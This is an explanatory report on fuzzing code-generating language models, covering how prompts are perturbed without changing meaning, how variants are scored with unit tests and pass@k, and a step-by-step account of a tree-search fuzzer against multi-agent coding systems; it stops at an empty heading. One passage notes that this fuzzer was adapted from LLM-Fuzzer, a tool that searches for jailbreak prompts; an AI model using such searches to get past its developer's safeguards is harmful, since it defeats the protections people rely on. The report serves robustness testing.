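# Fuzzing AI code generators: how perturbed prompts are scored and what counts as a successful fuzz

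## What is fuzzing, and what changes when the target is a model that writes code?

Fuzzing is automated software testing in which a tool, the fuzzer, feeds a system many altered or random inputs and watches for failures. Security engineers rely on it heavily. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. Researchers now also fuzz code generators, which are language models, or systems of several model agents, that write code from a request in ordinary language (the prompt). They start from an original prompt (the seed), alter it to produce variants, and look for a variant that makes the model write wrong, unstable or insecure code. Such a variant is called a fuzz success because it exposes a failure in the model.

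### The loop of a conventional fuzzer

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski developed at Google, is one of the most prominent conventional fuzzers, and many later ones share its basic design. The user gives it a program to test and a few small, valid input files, such as a picture or two for an image library. According to the documentation of Google's *american fuzzy lop*, AFL then works in a loop. It takes a file from its queue and tries to trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. It makes many mutated copies of the file and runs the program on each. If a copy sends the program from one piece of code to another in a way that no earlier run did, AFL adds that copy to the queue for later mutation. It then repeats the process with the next file until the user presses Ctrl-C.

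AFL mutates files crudely, without regard to what they mean. It flips bits one after another, adds or subtracts small numbers, and writes in values such as zero or the largest integer that fits. Later it piles up random edits and splices files together. To guide the search, AFL's compiler inserts a few instructions at each branch point of the program to record which block of code followed which in each run. Suppose one run passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order. A second run through A, B, C, A and E contains two new steps, from C to A and from A to E, so AFL keeps the file that produced it. If a third run only repeats steps already on record, AFL discards its file, however unusual the overall route is.

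This feedback helps a fuzzer reach much more code. *Technical Details*, a description of AFL's internals on the website of its successor, AFL++, includes a test on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of changes to text files. The starting input, a dummy text file, reached 156 blocks of code. Over a comparable number of runs, blind mutation reached 228 blocks, while AFL's method reached 1,765 and built a four-part change list in the utility's own format.

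AFL saves an input in a crashes folder if the program dies from a fatal signal, for instance after an illegal memory access, and in a hangs folder if the program exceeds a time limit. A developer then looks for the cause. Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) point out in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* that two AFL runs on the same program may find different bugs, because mutation is partly random. However, an input that crashed the program once will usually crash it again. If it doesn't, the most likely reason, according to AFL's documentation, is a mismatched memory limit.

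### Prompts, samples and unit tests

A code generator receives a prompt, often a sentence or two describing a function, and writes the program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The temperature (*T*) controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then the same prompt may produce different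 outputs, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes to details of implementation and hardware.

One prompt can therefore lead to many programs. Testers judge each program with unit tests, short checks that call a function on a given input and compare the result with the expected one. Two collections of small Python problems supply many of the prompts and tests in this field. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, each with a function header, a description and an average of 7.7 tests. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained their model, Codex, on a large share of the code on GitHub,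 where solutions to existing exercises are common.

The other collection is Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which Austin, Odena and colleagues presented in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It holds 974 tasks from crowdworkers, each with three tests, and the prompt gives the model those tests and a description, usually one sentence long. Some descriptions were vague (one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle), so the researchers checked and edited a subset of 426 tasks. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% on the original to 79% on the edited one. The editing also repaired odd function headers and tests that did not match the text, so clearer wording does not explain the whole gain. Still, the gap is an early hint of how much a score can depend on a prompt's wording.

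Chen and colleagues tested generated programs by running them, although comparing their text with a reference solution would take less computing and be safer. They objected to comparing text because a vast number of different programs do the same job. They also found that wrong programs from Codex often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap with the reference. They ran all the programs in a sandbox that isolated the unvetted code from the rest of the machine.

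Their summary score, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes all its tests. For each problem the tester generates *n* programs, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the number *c* that pass. The estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, drawn from the *n* without putting any back, all fail. Take *n* = 10 and *c* = 3. Then pass@1 is simply 0.3. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten and 21 ways to choose five that are all wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased.

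The pass rate and the best temperature both depend on *k*. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since more varied samples raise the odds that at least one is right. Pass@1 matches the situation of a person who asks for a function and uses the first answer. A fuzzing result is hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of samples.

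These verdicts depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests, as *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes. A function can pass seven or eight tests and still fail on an input that none of them covers. It can also pass every test and still contain a security hole, because these tests check only whether the function returns the right value.

### Three activities that share the name

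"Fuzzing with language models" can mean quite different things, and the figures from one do not carry over to another.

Some engineers use a language model as a tool for fuzzing ordinary software, in which case the target is the software, not the model. To test a library, a fuzzer needs a harness, a short program that passes its inputs to the function under test, and writing harnesses by hand is slow. Google used models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz and credited them with finding 26 new vulnerabilities, including one that had probably been in the encryption library OpenSSL for two decades. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) had coding agents write generators, programs that build valid test inputs from scratch, for seven Java libraries. These generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones on four of the seven, and adding AFL-style coverage feedback helped little.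 *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found that more than 10 of 56 model-written harnesses contained made-up function definitions, which let them compile.

A tester can also fuzz the code that a model has written, treating it like any other program. In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 96 algorithm exercises in 12 versions each, then fuzzed those of the 1,152 resulting programs that a classifier rated as risky. They looked for crashes, time-outs, signs of integer overflow and different outputs on identical inputs. Combining this with model-written unit tests raised the share of bugs found from 67.3% to 79.5%. Fuzzing can therefore help judge generated code where unit tests fall short.

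However, only five of the 12 versions of each exercise test whether wording matters. These five restate the original, for example by putting the examples first. Another six push the agent towards a bug, for example by insisting on an integer type that is too small, so a model that writes a buggy program in response has followed its instructions. The remaining version, the original, led to buggy programs 29% of the time, compared with 27% to 35% for the restated versions and 62.5% to 95% for those that push towards a bug.

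The rest of this report covers fuzzing the model itself through its prompts, with the program it writes serving as evidence about the model. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, did this to systems in which one model agent plans a solution and another writes the code. They reworded benchmark problems that a system had solved and searched for versions it could no longer solve. AFL's methods do not transfer directly to this search. Flipping a bit in an English sentence produces a typo or gibberish, so the changes have to produce valid English and, for this purpose, preserve the meaning. Instead of code coverage, Lyu and colleagues used two measures to choose which variants to mutate further: how much worse the generated code became, and how far the plan drifted from the plan for the original problem.

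### The oracle problem

An oracle is the rule or tool that decides whether an output is a failure. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the challenge of telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. AFL mostly avoids this problem because an illegal memory access is a fault in any program, so no one needs to know the correct output.

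Code written by a model can be wrong without crashing. For example, a Fibonacci function that returns 1 where it should return 0 still runs to the end and produces a whole number. A fuzzer could generate thousands of prompts and collect thousands of programs, but someone would still have to read them. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to plain fuzzing of models that work with code, because working out the expected output by hand is slow and error-prone.

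Conventional fuzzing can catch some wrong answers by turning them into crashes, which the fuzzer can detect. Google's documentation for AFL suggests modifying the target so that it aborts when two arithmetic libraries disagree about the same input, or when compressing and decompressing a file changes it. These checks need only a relation that must hold between results, not a list of correct answers.

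A metamorphic relation is a known link of this sort between a system's outputs for two or more related inputs. Asgari and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function, for which sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). Somebody who has no idea what the sine of 0.7 is can run a program on 0.7 and on π − 0.7, and if the answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. Zheng and colleagues state the general form. For a system that computes a function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of outputs *Y*, a metamorphic relation over *n* inputs is a set

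$$R \subset X^n \times Y^n$$

to which the inputs and their outputs together, $(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$, must belong if the system is correct. The tester picks some of the inputs freely and constructs the rest from them. In prompt fuzzing the freely chosen input is the seed and the constructed one is the variant.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the relation with two requests for the same function, "return the n-th Fibonacci number" and "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence." PairCoder, one of the multi-agent systems they tested, wrote correct code for the first wording but mishandled an edge case for the second. Both wordings leave open whether the sequence starts with 0 or 1, so that ambiguity alone cannot explain why only the first worked.

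A code generator outputs programs, and two correct Fibonacci functions may share hardly a line, so the metamorphic relation has to be that both programs compute the same results. No general method can establish this for every possible input, so testers check a finite set, usually the unit tests that come with the seed. If the variant really asks for the same program, the seed's tests are valid for it too, and testers can reuse one set for any number of rewordings, which saves a great deal of work. Without tests, a disagreement between the two programs shows that at least one is wrong but not which, and a mistake that both share goes undetected.

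This method works only if the alteration preserves the prompt's meaning, so that the same program is still the right answer. If a rewording accidentally changes the task, the tester is at fault. Sampling adds a difficulty that the sine example does not have. For the HumanEval problem about odd numbers at even positions, Chen and colleagues put the chance that a single Codex sample passes at 0.17. Two samples from the same prompt would then get different verdicts about 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83), even without rewording. One pass on the seed and one failure on the variant are weak evidence that the wording made the difference, so Lyu and colleagues ran each system ten times on every question.

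## How are prompts perturbed without changing what they ask for?

A prompt for a code generator often contains a function header (which includes the function's name), an English description (the docstring), and sometimes the first lines of the program. A tester can alter any of these parts. The risk of accidentally changing the task is small for edits such as adding a blank line and much larger for edits such as swapping one English word for another.

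### Characters, words, names and code

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 kinds of alteration to problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The alterations were changes a working programmer might plausibly make, such as a common typo or a different naming style, and the variants were drawn at random instead of being searched for to hurt a particular model. Most of the examples below come from two MBPP problems, one about finding long words in a string (a piece of text) and one about removing characters from a string.

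| Level | Alteration | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typos | "are at least" | "are ar leasy" |
| Words | Synonyms | "in a string" | "in a chain" |
| Words | Future tense | "which are" | "which will be" |
| Sentence | Translation into German and back | "all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" |
| Function name | Naming style | `find_char_long` | `findCharLong` |
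| Function name | Synonyms | `find_char_long` | `discover_char_long` |
| Partial code | New variable name | `s` | `lines` |
| Partial code | Different kind of loop | `for i in range(len(s))` | `while i < len(s)` |
| Partial code | Swapped operands | `a<b` | `b>a` |
| Layout | Indentation | spaces | tabs |

Small changes to a prompt can make a model fail a problem it had solved. One HumanEval problem asks for the decimal part of a number, so that 3.5 gives 0.5. CodeGen-16B-mono, an open model with 16 billion parameters, solved the original version. The typo alteration, which changes each character with a probability of 5%, turned "smaller" into "smeller" and "than" into "thai". For this variant, the model wrote a function that subtracts the whole part of the number and then adds it back, although the prompt still included the example with 3.5.

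Random edits can also change names that the program depends on. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Create a list a[][]", which a careless edit could turn into "Create a list [a][]". To prevent this, they parsed each prompt together with its reference solution, collected the names of functions, variables and types, and exempted them from changes to the description. When they altered a function's name on purpose, they changed every mention of it in the prompt. But the exemption did not cover ordinary English words with a technical meaning. In the table, "string" has become "chain". A programmer might work out what was meant from the context, but would hardly consider it the same request.

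To perturb code as well as text, the researchers added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt and had the models complete it. They then renamed variables, swapped one kind of loop for another or inserted dead code, such as a loop that runs zero times. They also made smaller changes to the layout. One problem asks for the sum of a list after squaring some entries, cubing others and leaving the rest unchanged. When the researchers added a blank line at the end of the half-written program, CodeGen-16B-mono omitted the branch for the unchanged entries and so left them out of the sum.

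Five software engineers compared 150 pairs of original prompts and variants and rated each variant's meaning as exactly preserved, slightly changed or totally changed. In 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved". CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model in the test, solved 40.7% of the MBPP problems from the original prompts, but only 16.3% when it had to succeed on every docstring variant of a problem. Syntax changes to partial code lowered its score the most, from 57.1% to 3.8% by the same strict standard.

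Later researchers have extended the method to other languages and other ways of producing variants. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) covers variations in style and grammar that experts and clients suggested for COBOL. In *SPARK*, Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to make 14 kinds of changes, such as putting a request into the passive voice, writing it all in capitals or turning it into a question. They aimed to get better code by generating programs from several wordings and choosing among them by agreement, but their variants, like a fuzzer's, must still ask for the same thing as the original prompt.

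### Rewriting formulas

English has no rules that guarantee two sentences mean the same, but algebra does for formulas. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore left the English text alone and rewrote only the formula in the prompt. Adding *a* to both sides of an equation, for example, changes its appearance but not its solutions:

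$$ax + b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad ax + a + b = a$$

The researchers defined 18 ways to rewrite equations and 12 ways to rewrite expressions, and applied up to five in a row. This produced about 4,000 variants from 52 prompts. They compiled the model's program, ran it and the prompt's correct C reference program on 100 random inputs, and compared the outputs, allowing for some rounding. They also ran the code generator five times per prompt to reduce the effect of chance.

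One prompt asks for every number that has exactly *b* digits and equals some natural number raised to the power *b*. GPT-4o used *a*^*b* as *x* when the formula was *x* = *a*^*b*, but when it was *x* + *b* = *a*^*b* + *b*, the model used *a*^*b* + *b* as *x* without subtracting *b*.

In the first experiment, on 33 of the prompts, the share of correct programs fell with each additional rewrite for every model. GPT-4o averaged 83.87%, or 87.4% when told to work step by step. The kind of task mattered more. Translation prompts only require the model to turn a formula into code, for instance to calculate the force between two bodies. Reasoning prompts require mathematics first, such as integrating that force to find the work needed to move one of the bodies. The models averaged 83.80% on translation and 42.86% on reasoning. Reasoning tasks are harder to begin with, so the loss relative to the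 original formulas is better evidence. That loss was about 8% for translation and 30% for reasoning.

Rewrites selected for the damage they had done in a trial run were more harmful than random ones. On the reasoning prompts, GPT-3.5 averaged 30.17% with random rewrites and 14.64% with rewrites from the most damaging half. But o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, lost only 1.95% under the same attack with five rewrites. The weakness may be much smaller in newer models, though o4-mini was the only reasoning model in the study.

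Sarker and colleagues also tried simplifying the formula automatically before giving it to the model. This raised the average share of correct programs from 54.05% to 74.42%, close to the level for the original formulas. Because the task stayed the same, the recovery is good evidence that the form of the formula caused most of the loss.

The guarantee holds for ordinary numbers but not always for integers in C. One of the rewriting rules divides both sides of an equation by the same number. C discards the remainder when dividing integers, so 3/2 and 2/2 both give 1. If a model copies the rewritten equation literally into a program for integers, the program may treat 3 and 2 as equal. The model has still implemented the formula incorrectly, but the original wording would not have created this risk.

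### Changing the task in a known way

Another approach changes what the prompt asks for, in ways that let software work out how the right answer changes. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) uses question templates with gaps for numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even integers in a list from index *p*1 to index *p*2, both inclusive. A tester can fill in 1 and 8, or 100 and 200. Each template comes with unit tests and a model solution that have the same gaps, so every version of the question gets matching tests. A generated program counts as correct if it is well formed, passes these tests and agrees with the model solution on random inputs.

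This design avoids the question of whether two wordings mean the same thing, but it measures whether a model that can solve a task for some values can solve it for others, rather than how the model handles rewording. *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, a larger follow-up by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, tested 22 models on 100 versions of each of 60 templates, five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1.32 million answers. The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both since superseded), had a median accuracy above 95% across the templates. Yet each had unusually low accuracy on between 9 and 14 templates, and many templates were solvable for some values but not for others.

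The versions of a question in Honarvar and colleagues' set aren't quite equally hard, although the researchers argue that they should be because only the values differ. One version asks for the elements between index 0 and index 1, both exclusive, so the right answer is always an empty list. The researchers included such edge cases on purpose, and a programmer might stumble over them too. Failing one still counts as a failure, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than failing with the values 100 and 200 after succeeding with 1 and 8.

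### Why a few bad variants matter

Researchers usually report the share of all variants that preserve the prompt's meaning, as they are supposed to. To interpret fuzzing results, readers need the share of *successful* variants that preserve it. This share can be much lower, because a variant that changes the task is much more likely to count as a success. The model may write exactly the program that the new wording requests and then fail tests written for the original.

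In a hypothetical run of 1,000 variants, 8 change the meaning of the prompt, so 99.2% are valid by the usual measure. If the model fails on all 8 and on 5% of the other 992 (about 50), the tester reports 58 successes, of which 8, or about 14%, are false.

More generally, let *q* be the share of variants that changed the meaning, *g* the failure rate on those and *f* the failure rate on the valid ones. Then

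$$\text{false share of successes} = \frac{qg}{qg + (1-q)f}$$

The share of failures that are false depends heavily on the model's failure rate *f*. With the same 8 bad variants, that share is under 2% for a weak model that fails on half of the valid variants, but about 45% for a strong model that fails on 1% of them. A set of variants that was good enough for the models of 2022 may therefore contain too many bad ones to test better models.

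Variants that change the task matter more under strict scoring. ReCode, for example, counts a problem as solved only when the model succeeds on all its variants, so one bad variant is enough to turn a solved problem into a failed one. If 1% of variants change the task, independently of one another, a problem with 50 variants has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

An older experiment on text classifiers shows how much supposedly harmless word substitutions can change meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. One program replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film, which changed the opinion expressed. People rated whether they agreed that the successful variants preserved the meaning, on a scale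 from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The averages were 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other. When the researchers tightened the rules for acceptable synonyms and added a grammar check, one program's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because stricter rules also leave the search with fewer words to try. But a search for variants that make a model fail will tend to find changes of meaning, since they are an easy way to cause a failure.

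### Checking that the meaning survived

The most direct way to check that a variant still asks for the same thing is to have people judge it. Three of Taherkhani's team reviewed 500 of their 12,586 variants and judged 96.4% of them equivalent to the original. The figure was only 79.6% for requests turned into questions, partly because GPT-4o had sometimes split a clear instruction into several questions that left the details open. An average over all types of alteration can therefore hide one that is unfit for use. Even 3.6% of bad variants would be a lot for fuzzing, because if the model failed on all of them and on 5% of the rest, about 43% of the successful fuzzes would be false.

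Human ratings also depend on what raters are asked. Morris and colleagues point out that raters may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, so testers should ask explicitly whether the change preserved the meaning. Raters still disagree when asked about meaning. In the ReCode check, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may also miss a difference that matters only for an unusual input, such as an empty list.

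Using embedding similarity to check whether a perturbed prompt keeps its meaning takes less work. A language model converts the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, and software computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues found averages of 0.93 for altered descriptions and 0.81 for altered function names, but individual scores are erratic. Capitalizing a few letters of the function name `intersperse` gave 0.21, whereas the same kind of change in `has_close_elements` gave 1.0. Descriptions with typos scored about as high as descriptions with synonyms (0.89 and 0.84 on MBPP), although a reader can usually repair a typo but cannot always undo a wrong synonym. The measure can also overrate similarity. Two Turbulence questions that differ only in one index would probably score close to 1, yet they require different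 programs.

If a task has a reference solution, the tester can check whether a variant of the prompt still conveys the task. A competent programmer writes a program from the variant alone, and the tester compares it with the reference on many inputs. If the two programs agree, the variant still conveys the task. Honarvar and colleagues did something similar for their templates. Two experienced programmers each solved one version of every question, and the discrepancies led the team to clarify 10 questions and correct 10 sets of tests. The method is laborious and covers only the inputs that the tester tries. A programmer may also guess what a garbled sentence was meant to say.

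An ambiguous seed prompt can also make a fuzz look successful when the model has done nothing unreasonable. In one of Taherkhani's examples, the task was to write statistics to a table, and the tests expected a column headed "key". The model kept producing "field" from the original prompt, but produced "key" when the request was rephrased as a question. The researchers attributed this to an ambiguity in the specification. A tester who started with the question and fuzzed it back into the original statement would record a success.

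For changes to code, software can do part of the checking. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes an audit of every final candidate before it counts as a successful attack, because false results concentrate among these candidates. If the attack renamed a variable, the audit checks that the new name appears everywhere it should and does not clash with another. If the attack inserted dead code, the audit checks that all the original statements are still there. The paper treats passing the audit as evidence that the change followed the rules, not as proof that the two programs are equivalent. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code after a review, similarly cautions that a change that is harmless in general may happen to touch the fault the reviewer wanted fixed.

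## How does a fuzzing run against a code generator work, step by step?

In a fuzzing run, the software uses earlier results to choose which prompts to alter next. If a rewording lowers a model's success rate from nine in ten to six in ten, the fuzzer may reword that version again, since another small change might make the model fail every time. This is meant to find more failures for the same effort, but it makes models harder to compare, because each one is tested on different variants. A tester can instead make one set of variants and run every model on it, as in ReCode.

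Some methods use earlier results to decide when to stop, but not how to write new variants. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest change to a task description that makes a model fail. They generate a batch of variants, measure how far each is from the seed, and test the closest ones first until the model fails. If it never fails, they generate more. If a model handles variants at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 but fails at 0.4, the last safe distance is 0.2 and the first failure is at 0.4. They average each of these numbers over all the tasks, and they need both because there may be no wording at a distance of 0.3.

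A steered search can also look for better prompts instead of worse ones. *Automated Prompt Engineering for Cost-Effective Code Generation Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes a method that swaps words in a prompt for similar ones to improve the resulting code. Users rarely have tests before the program exists, so the method uses a language model to write them. A fuzzer that uses benchmark problems as seeds already has tests for them.

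### Choosing and rewording a question

The systems that Lyu and colleagues fuzzed have a planner, a coder and a tester. The tester is an agent that runs the program and sends it back to the coder if it fails. The fuzzer starts with a pool of questions that the system already solves, so a failure on a reworded question is a worse result than the system got on the original.

The fuzzer then has to choose which question to reword. It could always pick the version that has given the system the most trouble so far, but it might waste its budget on one stubborn question and neglect others that would break easily. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for dividing effort between promising options and neglected ones. The original questions are the first branches of the tree, and each variant grows from the version that it rewords. *Evolutionary Mutation-based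 Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) applies the same idea to conventional fuzzing and gives the usual formula for scoring a branch *i*:

$$\text{UCB}_i = v_i + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here *v* is the branch's average reward, *n* is the number of visits to it, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and the constant *k* sets how much a low visit count raises the score. Take a parent with 20 visits and *k* = 0.5. A branch with an average reward of 0.30 and 16 visits scores about 0.52. A branch with an average of 0.15 and 4 visits scores about 0.58, so the search tries that one next. After each test, the search passes the reward back up the tree and updates the averages. Lyu and colleagues adapted their version of the search from LLM-Fuzzer, a tool that looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

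After choosing a question, the fuzzer picks one of four operators at random and has GPT-4o apply it. The examples below are invented, and the seed paraphrases a HumanEval problem.

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (Seed) | | "Remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of integers. Keep the rest in order." |
| Rephrase | Rewrites a sentence in other words | "From a list of integers, delete every element that appears at least twice. Keep the rest in order." |
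| Insert | Adds a sentence at the end | "Remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of integers. Keep the rest in order. The result contains only elements that occur exactly once." |
| Expand | Splits one sentence into two | "You have a list of integers in which some elements occur more than once. Remove all of those elements. Keep the rest in order." |
| Condense | Joins two sentences | "Remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of integers and keep the rest in order." |

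Insert is the riskiest of the four because it adds content. If GPT-4o adds a sentence that is slightly wrong, the variant contradicts itself.

### Running the system and scoring the variant

The system attempts the variant ten times, and the fuzzer runs each program on the tests that came with the seed. If all ten attempts fail, the variant counts as a fuzz success, and the fuzzer saves it and stops working on that question. A system that barely solved the seed could still fail all ten attempts by bad luck.

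If at least one attempt passes, the fuzzer calculates a reward, also known as the fitness of the variant. One part of it measures how much worse the code became:

$$R_C = \frac{a - b}{10}$$

where *a* is the number of the ten attempts on the seed that passed, and *b* is the same number for the variant. The other part measures how far the plan drifted:

$$R_P = 1 - \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}}{10}$$

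where $s_i$ is the embedding similarity between the plan from attempt *i* on the seed and the plan from attempt *i* on the variant. $R_P$ is zero if every pair matches exactly and grows as the plans diverge. The total reward is $R_C + R_P$. If it is above zero, the variant joins the pool and the fuzzer can reword it again.

The plan reward lets the search detect a variant that has disrupted planning before any test fails. But it also makes the rule for keeping variants very lax, because two plans for the same question will usually differ a little from sampling alone, so $R_P$ is nearly always positive. A variant that leaves the pass rate unchanged will therefore join the pool, and the fuzzer will discard a variant only if it raises the pass rate by more than the plan drift. With so lax a rule, the fuzzer must rely mostly on the tree search to guide it.

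Such a search could also be guided by something other than a reward for worse output. *FLARE* (2026), a fuzzer for multi-agent systems, guides its search by tracking which agent behaviours its tests have exercised so far.

Suppose a system passes nine of ten attempts on the seed about repeated elements, where the correct program turns [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3]. The fuzzer selects this question and draws the expand operator. The system passes six of ten attempts on the expanded version, so $R_C$ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The plans have an average similarity of 0.92 to the earlier plans, so $R_P$ = 0.08. The total is 0.38, and the fuzzer adds the expanded version to the pool.

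Later the tree search returns to this version and draws the condense mutation, which joins its last two sentences into "Remove all of those elements and keep the rest in order." In every attempt, the planner now shortens the task to "remove all duplicates", and the coder writes a program that keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3]. All ten programs fail, so the fuzzer records a success and drops the question. The numbers are made up, but Lyu and colleagues observed this misreading of "duplicates" in one of their failures.

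A run ends when it has used 10,000 queries or emptied the pool. The fuzzer also drops a question after selecting it 15 times, to avoid getting stuck. These limits matter because a single execution can use up to 10,000 tokens, according to Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *CAM*, a later study of multi-agent code generators. If each execution counts as one query, a full run covers only 1,000 variants and may use up to 100 million tokens.

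### How far the scores fell

Lyu and colleagues tested three systems. Self-Collaboration Code Generation (SCCG) has one agent each for planning, coding and testing. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, and PairCoder generates several plans and chooses among them. Each system ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all now several generations old. The questions came from four datasets: versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests, CodeContest (competition problems) and CoderEval (drawn from real GitHub projects). This made 36 combinations of system, model and dataset.

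Pass@10 fell in all of them, by 7.9% to 83.3% of the starting score. With ten attempts per question, pass@10 is simply the share of questions with at least one correct program. These are some of the results:

| System and model | Dataset | Pass@10 before | Pass@10 after | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | MBPP | 73.8% | 67.9% | 7.9% |
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | HumanEval | 84.8% | 76.2% | 10.1% |
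| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | HumanEval | 81.7% | 67.1% | 17.9% |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | 70.7% | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| PairCoder, GPT-4o | CoderEval | 47.6% | 15.9% | 66.7% |
| SCCG, GPT-3.5 | CodeContest | 10.9% | 3.6% | 66.7% |
| MetaGPT, DeepSeek | CodeContest | 15.2% | 2.4% | 83.3% |

The largest percentage drops mostly come from combinations that solved few questions to begin with. MetaGPT with DeepSeek lost 21 of the roughly 25 CodeContest questions it had solved. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, it lost 49 of about 116, so the percentage drop was about half as large even though it lost more questions. A system that solves only 15% of a dataset probably solves many of those questions only some of the time, which makes them easier to lose.

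The query budget may exaggerate the contrast between datasets. If each execution counts as a query and every combination had its own budget, the fuzzer could try only about three variants for each of the more than 300 MBPP questions that PairCoder with GPT-4o had solved. For MetaGPT's 25 or so CodeContest questions, it could try as many as the cap of 15 selections allowed. Lyu and colleagues attribute the larger drops on CodeContest and CoderEval to longer, more complex questions, which is plausible, but a more thorough search of those questions could also have contributed.

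The study's text and table disagree in places. Lyu and colleagues describe SCCG's 66.7% drop with GPT-3.5 on CodeContest as the highest, but their table contains four larger ones. The table also lists a 43.6% drop for PairCoder with GPT-3.5 on CodeContest, but the score fell from 23.6% to 10.3%, a drop of about 56%. The 43.6% is the share of solved questions that remained solved. These errors do not change the overall pattern.

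The drop was smaller with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5 in 11 of the 12 pairings of system and dataset. The exception was MetaGPT on CoderEval, where the drops were almost equal (27.6% with GPT-4o and 26.9% with GPT-3.5). Newer models may therefore lose less, but the study did not test any.

PairCoder held up best on HumanEval and MBPP, which the researchers credit to its choosing among several plans. On CoderEval it lost between 41% and 76%. PairCoder relies on example tests to correct its code, which CoderEval does not supply, so robustness to wording may depend on whether the system has another source of information about the task.

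The scores after fuzzing are worst cases. A question counts as lost if the fuzzer found even one variant that the system failed in all ten attempts, however many other variants it solved. A 10% drop therefore does not mean that a user who words a request differently has a 10% chance of failure. On the other hand, pass@10 does not change if the system goes from ten correct programs in ten to one in ten, although a user who takes the first answer would notice the difference.

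### Whether the variants kept their meaning

Lyu and colleagues checked the operators by manually reviewing 500 randomly chosen variants and found that 99.2% preserved the question's meaning. The average embedding similarity between variants and originals was 98.4%, which is weaker evidence.

They also examined 150 of the variants that had made a system fail. Of these, 14 (9.3%) were invalid because the original requirement was ambiguous and the rewording had changed its meaning. That rate is more than ten times the 0.8% found among all variants. Any search for failures will turn up a higher share of invalid variants to some extent, but the reward may increase it further, because the fuzzer rewards altered plans and a change of meaning tends to alter the plan.

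Invalid variants cannot account for most of the failures. If the invalid variants were spread evenly, removing them would reduce a drop of 42% to about 38%.

### Where the failures arose

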